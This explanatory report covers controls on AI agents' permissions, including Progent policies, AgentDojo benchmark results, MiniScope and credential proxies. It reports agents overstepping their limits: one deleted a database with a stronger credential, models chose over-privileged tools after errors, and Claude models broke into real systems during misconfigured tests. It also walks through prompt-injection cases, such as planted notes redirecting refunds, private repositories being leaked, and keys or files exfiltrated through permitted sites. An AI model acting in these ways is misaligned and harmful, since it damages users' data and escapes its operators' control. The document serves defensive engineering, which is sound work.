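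A platform that forbids authors to approve their own changes enforces the rule by comparing the author's name with the approver's. If the agent authors a change under its own service identity, Ben can start the agent and approve its work without breaking the rule, even though no other human was involved. A delegated token records that the agent was working for Ben, so the platform can require someone else to approve the change.

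The best-known evidence on approvals comes from DORA, a research programme that studies how organisations deliver software. Many companies require approval from outside the team, by a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes). DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which presents findings from its 2019 report, says that this slowed delivery. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of production changes that cause a failure and need repair. Its data supported its explanation that slow approvals lead teams to release larger, riskier batches of changes less often. DORA recommends peer review within the team, backed by automated tests and monitoring.

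An earlier book from the same programme, *Accelerate* (2018), reached a similar result. A passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that teams with outside approval also took longer to restore service, while their change fail rate was no better. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, teams with peer review or no approval process performed better, and teams that required outside approval for all changes performed worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. These are correlations, and companies may have adopted heavier approvals partly because their systems were already fragile.

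### Whether the finding applies to agents

DORA's argument against distant committees should also apply to code that an agent writes and sends through the normal pipeline. A committee that barely knows a system will not understand a change better because an agent wrote it, and waiting for approval still encourages large batches of changes.

The results for teams without any approval process are a poor guide to agents' work, however, because in those teams a person wrote each change and presumably understood it. If a team removes review from an agent's work, it may ship changes that no person has read. This can happen even where review formally exists. An Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether." Agents can also produce changes faster than colleagues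 can read them, which puts pressure on reviewers even when every batch is small.

The change fail rate is also the wrong measure for rare disasters. A broken button and a deleted environment each count as one failure, so a gate that stopped only deletions could prevent much of the damage and hardly change the rate. DORA advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely. For agents, this favours approval of destructive production actions by a colleague who knows the system, rather than approval by a manager of everything an agent touches. This is an inference, since both sets of findings predate coding agents.

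### The retail outages of March 2026

Three weeks after the Cost Explorer dispute, a similar argument began over Amazon's retail website. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, the note also told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, and that someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting.

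Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company wrote that its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. It also denied that AWS was involved or that Amazon had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

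NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems, in which two people must review an engineer's work before a change. Amazon's denial may still be narrowly accurate if the requirement applies to every change, with or without AI, but it conflicts with the Financial Times' report of a rule specifically for AI-assisted changes. The programme adds approvals in response to outages, which DORA warns can make matters worse by slowing releases and increasing the number of changes in each one.

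The same documents link Amazon's assistant Q to an outage on March 2 in which Amazon lost 120,000 orders. Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on March 5, after someone deployed a production change without following the formal documentation and approval process. Nobody knows whether a reviewer would have caught the fault, but the deployment system evidently allowed the change without a review.

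Restricting the AI tool's permissions would not have prevented the wiki incident, because the engineer carried out the action. An ordinary log would name the engineer but might not include the tool's advice. Bad advice remains a risk even when an agent has read-only access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent to investigate alarms with read-only access to AWS accounts. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls. In one case it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm at 2:33 a.m., and the engineer on call decided what to do. The agent could not delete an AWS environment itself, but its advice could still lead an engineer to delete one. To make the advice easier to check, the team has the agent link every claim to the query that produced it.

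## Progent checks every tool call against a policy

A delegated token can confine an agent to one user and one task, but someone still has to decide which permissions the task needs. Ordinary credentials often grant far more than that. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses a classic access token to connect to GitHub, a site that stores code. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. Attackers can exploit the extra permissions. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led one agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

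A token that could only read one repository would have prevented that attack, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. Instead of a fixed role broad enough for both, an operator can use a task-scoped grant, which gives permissions for one task and expires when it ends. A per-call rule also checks the values inside each tool call. These three controls would handle the request to summarise open issues as follows.

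| Attempted call | Role: all the user's repositories | Task-scoped grant: read this repository | Per-call rule: read open issues in this repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an open issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the repository's code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read a private repository | Yes | No | No |
| Change code | Yes | No | No |

AWS recommends giving each agent a role with only the tools its tasks require, and checking calls where the tools run instead of relying on the agent's judgment.

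### A policy for one refund

Progent is a system for writing and enforcing per-call rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, which they revised in May 2026, place its check between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, and each rule has the form

*E* *t* when {*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}, fallback *f*

where *E* is either "allow" or "forbid", *t* is the name of a tool, and each *e* is a condition on the tool's arguments. All the conditions must hold for the rule to apply. They can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. The fallback *f* determines what happens when Progent blocks a call. It can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message to the model.

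For the customer whose order 1182 never arrived, a small policy might look like this:

```
forbid  refund     when amount > 50
allow   get_order  when order = 1182
allow   refund     when order = 1182
```

Suppose the agent tries to refund $40 on order 1182. Progent finds the two rules about refunds and tests the "forbid" rule first. That rule only blocks refunds over $50, so it does not apply. The "allow" rule applies, so the call goes through unchanged.

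Now suppose the agent has read the planted delivery note and tries to refund $40 on order 1190. The "forbid" rule again does not apply, but neither does the "allow" rule, because the order number is wrong. When no rule applies, Progent blocks the call. It also blocks calls to any tool the policy doesn't mention. By default, the model receives a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so the agent can still complete the original refund. The check is ordinary code with no language model, so the wording of the note cannot change the result.

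The conditions can use only the call's arguments and fixed values, so Progent cannot look up whether order 1182 belongs to this customer. The shop has to check that before adding the order number to the policy.

### Using a role as the outer limit

Progent lets operators separate rules that apply to every customer, such as the shop's $50 refund limit, from rules for a single task, such as this customer's order number. People write the generic policy by hand, and it stays fixed while the agent works. Progent checks this policy first and checks the task's policy only if the generic one neither allows nor forbids the call. If the generic policy contains the $50 limit, no task policy can permit a $60 refund.

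A role works as an outer limit only if it is written as prohibitions. If the generic policy allows refunds, that decision is final and Progent never checks the rule about order 1182. If the generic policy has no rule for a tool, the task policy can still allow it. Shi and colleagues write that the combined policies never permit more than the generic policy does, but under their algorithm this is true only if calls that the generic policy leaves undecided count as permitted. An operator turning an RBAC role into a generic policy should therefore forbid every tool outside the role and update the list when someone adds a tool.

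Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines a similar arrangement for companies. An agent's role limits which permissions it can ever hold, a classifier narrows these to suit the current task, and separate rules prohibit certain combinations of permissions.

### Who writes the policy, and how it changes

Progent uses a language model to write a new policy for each request, since nobody can write them all by hand. The model sees only the list of tools and the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is benign. At this point the model has not read anything that an attacker could have planted.

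The agent may learn something during the task that calls for a different policy. After each tool call, a model decides whether an update might be needed, based on the call but not its result. If the answer is yes, the model drafts a new policy, this time with the result in view. Planted text could influence this draft, so Progent compares it with the current policy before using it. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A draft *P*′ is a narrowing if

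*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and Progent then applies it automatically. Any other draft is an expansion and needs approval. To tell them apart, Progent uses a solver, a program that can determine whether any possible call would satisfy the new policy but not the old one.

In the refund example, the order record might show that the customer paid $40. A draft that lowers the limit to $40 narrows the policy, while one that adds order 1190 expands it, however persuasive the delivery note is. Between approvals, the set of calls open to the agent can only shrink. The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion.

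*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial text in a tool's results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its limits. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the approver must still judge whether an expansion is justified.

### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the main test that Shi and colleagues used. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker's instructions are in data that the agent's tools return. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 security cases from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks.

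Ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts afterwards to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The first two measures matter because an agent that refused every call would stop every attack but complete none of the user's tasks.

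Shi and colleagues also ran ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. In all these tests, GPT-4o wrote the policies.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

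With Progent, task completion on AgentDojo stayed level or fell marginally when there were no attacks, depending on the agent's model, and rose under attack. A simpler defence, in which a model selects the necessary tools at the start but sets no conditions on their arguments, lost more useful work and stopped fewer attacks. Such a filter must either remove the payment tool, which prevents the agent from paying a bill, or keep it and let the agent pay anyone. The comparison is good evidence for checking arguments as well as tool names.

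The 1.0% attack success rate mainly shows that GPT-4o seldom wrote a policy that let the attack through. It is limited evidence about the solver because Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee that permissions only shrink did not apply. Keeping the initial policy fixed gave 2.5%. Rejecting all expansions did slightly better than accepting them all, and a careful human reviewer reduced attack success to zero. Attacks that told the policy-writing model to permit more tools raised the success rate only slightly.

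The researchers left out two travel attacks that steer the agent to a different legitimate hotel, since Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions. The only overhead they report is the share of policy updates that expanded permissions and so needed approval, which was 6%. They give no figure for added time or cost, although Progent needs a model to write the first policy and to consider an update after every tool call.

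The figure may be higher than 6% in real work. Shi and colleagues note that many AgentDojo requests state their goals clearly, which makes it easy to write a good policy at the start. A newer benchmark called AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that follows legitimate instructions in a document would probably need more expansions, and an approver would find each one harder to tell apart from an attack.

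### When a model grants too much

A policy that is too narrow soon causes a visible failure, but one that is too broad may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. On ASB, most attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Adding human-written rules to the policies blocked all of these attacks, but people make mistakes in policies too. Telling the model to be more cautious is not a complete remedy. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed while granting others that were sensitive or went unused.

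MiniScope avoids this problem by calculating permissions instead of asking a model for them. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from OAuth scopes, the bundles of permissions that services such as Gmail already define. From each service's documentation, MiniScope works out which methods (individual operations, such as reading a message) each scope permits. A scope that permits everything another does, and more, ranks above it. The agent then submits its planned calls, and MiniScope finds the set of scopes that minimises

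Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 if it does not, and at least one selected scope must cover each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the best set, because several scopes can authorise the same method. This is true of 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods.

The user can allow the resulting scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuse them. MiniScope then checks each call and acts as a credential proxy for those that pass.

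Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with five models by giving them the same plans and scope descriptions. For plans involving several applications, GPT-5 chose scopes that permitted 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's. The ratio was 1.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.19 for the smaller Qwen3-30B. The researchers also found six commercial connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods but needed only 32. The interface described it as read-only, but its permissions let it change and delete email.

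MiniScope added 1 to 6% to running time, but the burden on users was heavier. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm 18 to 60% of the requests, depending on how cautious the users were.

The result is minimal only for the plan that the agent submits and the measure used to compare sets of methods. Counting the methods in each set gives deleting an email the same weight as reading one, although developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the minimal set is unique. If two sets tie, the calculation gives no reason to prefer the one that exposes less sensitive data.

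MiniScope also restricts only scopes. Once a user lets an agent send email, an attacker can still change the recipient, which a Progent rule could prevent. A system could combine the two, using MiniScope to calculate which scopes an agent gets and Progent rules to restrict the arguments it can use within them. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar extension but warn that users asked to approve such details might start approving everything without reading it.

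### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Even a well-enforced policy may leave an agent with several ways to do the same job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which ones agents choose. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful than necessary, any of which could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and audit log, while a more powerful one bypasses them by writing directly to the database.

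The ordinary tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors caused much of the escalation. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in five scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The agent at PocketOS also turned to a more powerful credential after it hit an obstacle.

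General safety training did not reliably help. One model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% after it was trained to refuse harmful requests, but another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Yang and colleagues also found that an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool helped, though its effect weakened as errors accumulated.

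An agent might choose better if it could see how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in October on eight models in the same scenarios. They added a note to each tool's description with a class (read, write or administer) and a rating from 1 to 10. The ordinary tools for changing a manager were rated 3 or 4, and the powerful ones 8 or 9. The agents could ignore the notes. The large model Qwen3.5-397B shows the pattern most clearly.

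| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes halved premature escalation, but mostly by delaying it. In a scenario about publishing an article, the agent without guidance tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With the notes, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching. With the notes and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. The instruction recommended retrying, which may explain much of its advantage.

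The notes reduced premature escalation in every model that escalated early at a measurable rate. Irrelevant notes about response times did not reduce it in any model, so the content of the privilege notes mattered. The notes' effect on task completion varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever escalated early, but without guidance it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it stopped after three errors and reported them. An operator may prefer that to needless use of administrator rights, but someone then has to finish the task.

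Even with both kinds of guidance, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool it didn't need in 39.3% of scenarios, so guidance can supplement enforcement but not replace it. When a task doesn't need direct database access, the policy should leave that tool out, and Progent will block it by default. But if a model writes the policy, it also has to recognise that the ordinary tools are sufficient. Neither study tested whether models that choose over-privileged tools also write over-privileged policies.

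### Calls that no rule covers

Progent can protect an existing agent without code changes if the user routes the agent's connections through a proxy. However, the agent's built-in tools may bypass the proxy, which then cannot block them. Developers can cover these tools by adding Progent to the agent's own code. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not authorise individual calls by default, so developers have to add this check themselves.

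Some tools are also too general for simple rules. A command-line tool may take a single piece of text that could list a folder or delete a database, so a useful rule has to interpret the command. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that recognises some common read-only commands. It also sets a limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository, and sub-agents only get permissions within that limit.

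Browser agents pose a similar difficulty because they act through clicks and keystrokes, which reveal little about their effects. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. It can identify a purchase from these requests, whichever button the agent clicked, but it relies on website developers to explain what the requests mean.

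A rule about names and arguments also depends on the tool doing what its description says. If a report-writing tool starts sending its input to an outside company, the call looks the same as before. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool may read, the recipients it may send data to and the changes it may make. The enforcement point could then compare those effects with the policy, but it would still miss some effects if the contract left them out.

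A system can also lose a restriction when it translates a policy into a credential. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a policy allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, but the resulting credential permits it to send any email. The mail service would then accept a message to Bob. Progent would stop that message if the agent sent it through a tool that Progent checks, but not if the agent could use the credential some other way.

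### Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

The policy for order 1182 allows a $40 refund, and it allows the same refund again a minute later because the rule has no record of earlier calls. A policy update could remove the refund tool after the first payment, but Progent's guarantee does not require such an update. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes several systems that check a call against the history of the task. One of them, VIGIL, can enforce requirements on the order of events and on where values came from. These systems can only account for calls they observe.

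The theft from private repositories was a combination of this kind. Reading a public issue, reading private code and posting text online are all ordinary actions for a coding assistant. Together, they let a stranger use the assistant to get private data out of the company. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose an absolute limit on such combinations. Their example forbids an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. The record of permissions the agent has held lasts for the whole session, even after those permissions end. An agent that had read a public issue and then private code could not get permission to publish anything until someone discarded its working memory.

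Below that ceiling, each additional permission would draw on a limited budget, and its price would rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent has already reached, the multiplier is

*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two, and the system never grants all three. Extra permissions would also expire automatically. This addresses the problem of agents keeping permissions they no longer need, which *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes from authorising individual calls because it can occur even when every call is legitimate. MiniScope's option to allow a scope permanently has this problem.

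Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa have not tested their proposal and say its effectiveness is an open question. A strict ceiling would block some legitimate work, such as answering a public bug report after consulting private code. Surapani and colleagues count limiting combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

The problem is harder when a dangerous combination of permissions is split across several agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's session record would track sub-agents, but not data that reaches an unrelated agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore examines permissions across all of a company's agents before they run. It can identify combinations that call for narrower permissions or an approval gate, where a reviewer has to judge the actions together.

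## Claude Managed Agents keep credentials outside the sandbox

A policy like Progent's governs only the calls that pass through its check. If the agent holds a service's key, code it writes can call the service directly, and a planted instruction can make the agent send the key to an attacker. An ordinary vault does not prevent this, because it gives the agent the key when needed. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that putting a stored secret into the agent's environment exposes it to any code the agent writes.

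Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for other companies. Its credential proxies let an agent use a key without receiving it.

### How agents leak the secrets they hold

Credentials often leak without an attacker. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found credential leaks in 520 of the 17,022 skills they examined. Skills are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Of the 1,371 issues they classed as vulnerabilities, 1,007 came from code that printed a secret while it ran. Programmers often print values to find bugs, and in an ordinary program the output goes to a screen or a log. Agent frameworks copy it into the model's context, so a user can get the secret by asking for it.

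Secrets also accumulate on the machines where agents run. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's start-up file contained 12 keys, and any program on another agent's machine could read all of that agent's stored credentials.

Coding agents can write secrets into code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that listed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

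GitGuardian sells secret detection, and its comparison doesn't prove that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. From April, commits made with Claude Code were about twice as long as others, so each had more room for a secret. The developers using it may also have been less experienced or worked on projects that need more keys. By December the gap in leak rates had closed, with Claude Code commits leaking 13 secrets per 1,000. GitGuardian's highest reported monthly rate, 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, is below the 3.2% average for the year, so it must have counted leaks differently for the two figures.

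Tool servers are another source of leaks. These programs offer tools to agents, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and their configuration files often contain keys. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to paste keys into the file.

### From the vault to the outgoing request

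Anthropic's first version of the service had the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote all shared one container, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, an attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic did not want to rely on guesses about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. Instead, it moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where code in the sandbox cannot reach them.

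Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how a developer uses the current design. Suppose the shop from the refund example runs its support agent on the service.

1. The shop creates a vault and stores the payment company's key in it. The field is write-only, which means that Anthropic's API accepts the key but never returns it.
2. When a customer asks for help, the shop starts a session and supplies the vault's ID instead of the key.
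3. Claude calls a tool, or runs a program in the sandbox, that sends a request to the payment company.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox finds the key in the session's vault, adds it to the request and forwards the request.
5. The payment company responds, and the agent receives the response.

The vault belongs to the session, not the agent, so a company can configure one agent and run it for many users, each with their own credentials. Steps 3 and 4 vary with how the agent connects to the outside service.

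### Tool servers, placeholders and Git

The vault stores each tool server's credential under the server's web address. When Claude calls one of the server's tools, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential and makes the call, so even the harness never holds the credential. Anthropic can renew expired OAuth tokens. When several agents work in one session, they share the vault, and any agent whose definition lists the server can use its credential. A sub-agent therefore uses the same credential as the main agent, not one with fewer permissions.

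Many command-line programs read their key from an environment variable instead of using a tool server. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Managed Agents sets this variable to a meaningless placeholder. When the program sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy substitutes the real key as the request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic strongly recommends that developers restrict the substitution to a list of domains. With that restriction, if a planted instruction makes the agent send the variable to an attacker's website, the attacker receives only the placeholder.

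The proxy substitutes keys in both the headers and the body of a request by default, but developers can also limit substitution to the headers, the technical lines that precede the body. Most services read the key from a header, while the body often contains text the agent is working on. Suppose the key is for a note-taking service, and an attacker plants an instruction to save a note containing the placeholder. If the proxy substitutes keys in the body, the service will save the real key as a note, which the agent can then read.

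Some programs do not work with placeholders. Programs that sign AWS requests, for example, use the key to calculate a signature, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. Other programs exchange a long-lived key for a temporary token. The proxy changes only outgoing requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

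Other companies use the same technique. OpenAI's *Shell* describes "domain secrets", which appear to the model as placeholder names. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) shows how to do it with Google's managed agents.

Git needs a credential to copy a private repository and to send changes back. According to Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the developer supplies a GitHub token when creating the session. The service uses the token to copy the repository while preparing the sandbox, and connects the copy to GitHub so that the agent can later fetch and send changes without handling the token. This does little to limit what the token permits. Anthropic lists the same minimum permission for copying a private repository as for proposing changes to one, so a token issued only for reading a repository can also write to it.

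### Rotation, revocation and short-lived credentials

In Managed Agents, a developer rotates a secret, or replaces it with a new one, by writing the new value to the vault. Running sessions pick up the change without a restart because Managed Agents periodically looks up the credentials again. Archiving a credential erases the secret but keeps a record for auditors, while deleting it removes both. Neither action is described as revoking the secret, which would make Slack or GitHub stop accepting it, so anyone who copied it earlier could probably still use it.

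Companies often leave leaked secrets active for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

HashiCorp Vault, a program for managing secrets, can create credentials that expire automatically. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* calls these dynamic secrets. Suppose Ben's repair agent needs to read the billing database. The harness requests access from Vault, which creates a temporary database login with read permission and returns it with a lease stating how long the login will last. The harness can renew the lease up to a maximum, HashiCorp explains, and Vault revokes the login when the lease runs out.

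An operator can also revoke a lease early. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* gives the example of AWS keys, which Vault deletes from AWS as soon as someone revokes the lease. A single command can revoke every AWS key Vault has issued, which helps during a break-in when nobody knows which keys the intruder has.

The difference in lifetime can be very large. A 90-day token lasts 90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes, so it is usable for

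129,600 / 15 = 8,640

times as long as a 15-minute one. If each leaks at a random moment in its life, a thief has 45 days on average to use the first and seven and a half minutes to use the second.

Shortening a credential's lifetime does not reduce the risk by the same factor. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a hijacked agent that already has a working credential can do a lot in 15 minutes. If the harness keeps renewing the lease, the agent has even longer. Short lifetimes help most when someone finds a secret later, in an old log or a public repository.

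The agent can still read a dynamic secret, such as a database login, if Vault returns it to code in the sandbox. To prevent this, an operator can have the proxy request the login from Vault and keep it outside the sandbox.

### Tests of the boundary

Pluto Security (2026), a security vendor, examined the public beta of Managed Agents in April and concluded that secrets in the vault never enter the sandbox. But the agent could read ordinary environment variables, attached files and its own instructions, so the vault does not protect a key that a developer pastes into any of those.

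In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report a more systematic test of a product with a similar design, Corvic Security Vault, which they tested on September 27, 2026. They all work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. Code in Corvic's sandbox receives the names of connections to outside services, and a trusted component adds the credential for each connection.

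The researchers gave the code one connection at a time and ran 16 checks, each with an expected result set in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the component was supplying the credential. The code then looked for the credential in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the headers of its own request, and did not find it. It also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none had received the credential. All 16 checks gave the expected result. The GitHub request was needed because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed the other checks.

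One connection failed because the economic data service FRED requires the key in the web address, and Corvic's component put it in a header. FRED rejected the request, but the key stayed secret. Anthropic's placeholders might fail with such a service too, since the documentation lists only headers and the body as places where they are replaced.

This is reasonable evidence that Corvic's product works as designed in simple cases. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, in which a permitted site sends the request on to another address, or an attack on the permitted site itself. Their checks were fixed code, so they also did not test what a hijacked model could do with the connection.

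### A proxy prevents theft but not harmful use

A credential proxy adds the key to harmful requests as well as useful ones. A proxy that attached PocketOS's token to every request to Railway's API would also have attached it to the deletion request. The table shows what a hijacked support agent could do if the shop's key allowed it to issue refunds and change the account that receives the shop's money.

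| Attempted action | Key fetched from a vault | Credential proxy | Proxy and network limits | Both, plus limits on each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the key to an attacker | Possible | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send customer files to an attacker | Possible | Possible | Only through a permitted site | Only through a permitted request |
| Change the shop's bank account | Possible | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
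| Refund the wrong order | Possible | Possible | Possible | Depends on the rule |

Kenney and colleagues reached a similar judgment about their own product. They scored eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' opinions, not measurements, but the smaller drop makes sense because moving a token into a vault does not change what the token permits.

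A broker can also limit which requests an agent can make. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent but in a separate process. The agent asks for permission for a specific action and receives a handle that works only in its current session, for a limited time and number of uses. For a web request, the permission specifies the site, the path on that site, the method (such as reading or submitting data) and the structure of the body. The shop could therefore allow requests that create a refund but not requests that change its bank account. For SSH, a standard way to run commands on another machine, the permission specifies the machine, the user and a template for the command.

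Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. When a prompt told the agent to reveal a web service's key, the other two systems leaked it in every trial and CapSeal never did. No system leaked an SSH key. The researchers also tried to get the agents to contact the wrong site or run a forbidden command, but this did not happen with any of the systems, including the two without CapSeal's narrower permissions. The experiment therefore supports keeping the key away from the agent, but does not show that the narrower permissions prevented any harm. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, so the delay is little reason to avoid it.

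Deciding whether to refund order 1182 or order 1190 takes a per-call rule like those in Progent, because specifying the structure of a request doesn't determine which order qualifies. A proxy can also help enforce the rule, because the agent's built-in tools may otherwise bypass the check. In Kodathala's gateway, the agent refers to each secret by name and the gateway fills in the value only after authorising the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key to use.

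*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes going further by keeping agents' keys in hardware and adding a person's approval for individual actions.

### Network limits

The proxy protects only the credential, so a hijacked agent may still be able to send out customer records or source code without one. Preventing that requires limiting where the sandbox can connect.

Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes two networking modes. Under limited networking, the sandbox can reach only the sites on a list, which is empty until the developer adds some. Under unrestricted networking, the sandbox can reach almost any site, and the agent can run commands in it through the bash tool without approval by default. Anthropic writes that "model behavior is not a security control" and recommends limited networking unless the agent must visit sites that nobody can list in advance.

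Confusingly, the sandbox's list of sites and the credential's list are both called `allowed_hosts`. The credential's list determines which sites can receive the key, while the sandbox's list determines which sites can receive any data. A developer who fills in only the credential's list protects the payment key but not the customer records. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during misconfigured security tests, and said that isolating the tests from the internet as intended would have prevented the break-ins.

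An agent can still leak data through a permitted site. If a developer lets the agent install software packages, the service also allows access to code hosts, including GitHub and GitLab. An attacker could plant instructions for the agent to upload files to GitHub and include their own GitHub token. Because GitHub is permitted and the token is valid, the network limit and the credential proxy would not necessarily stop the upload.

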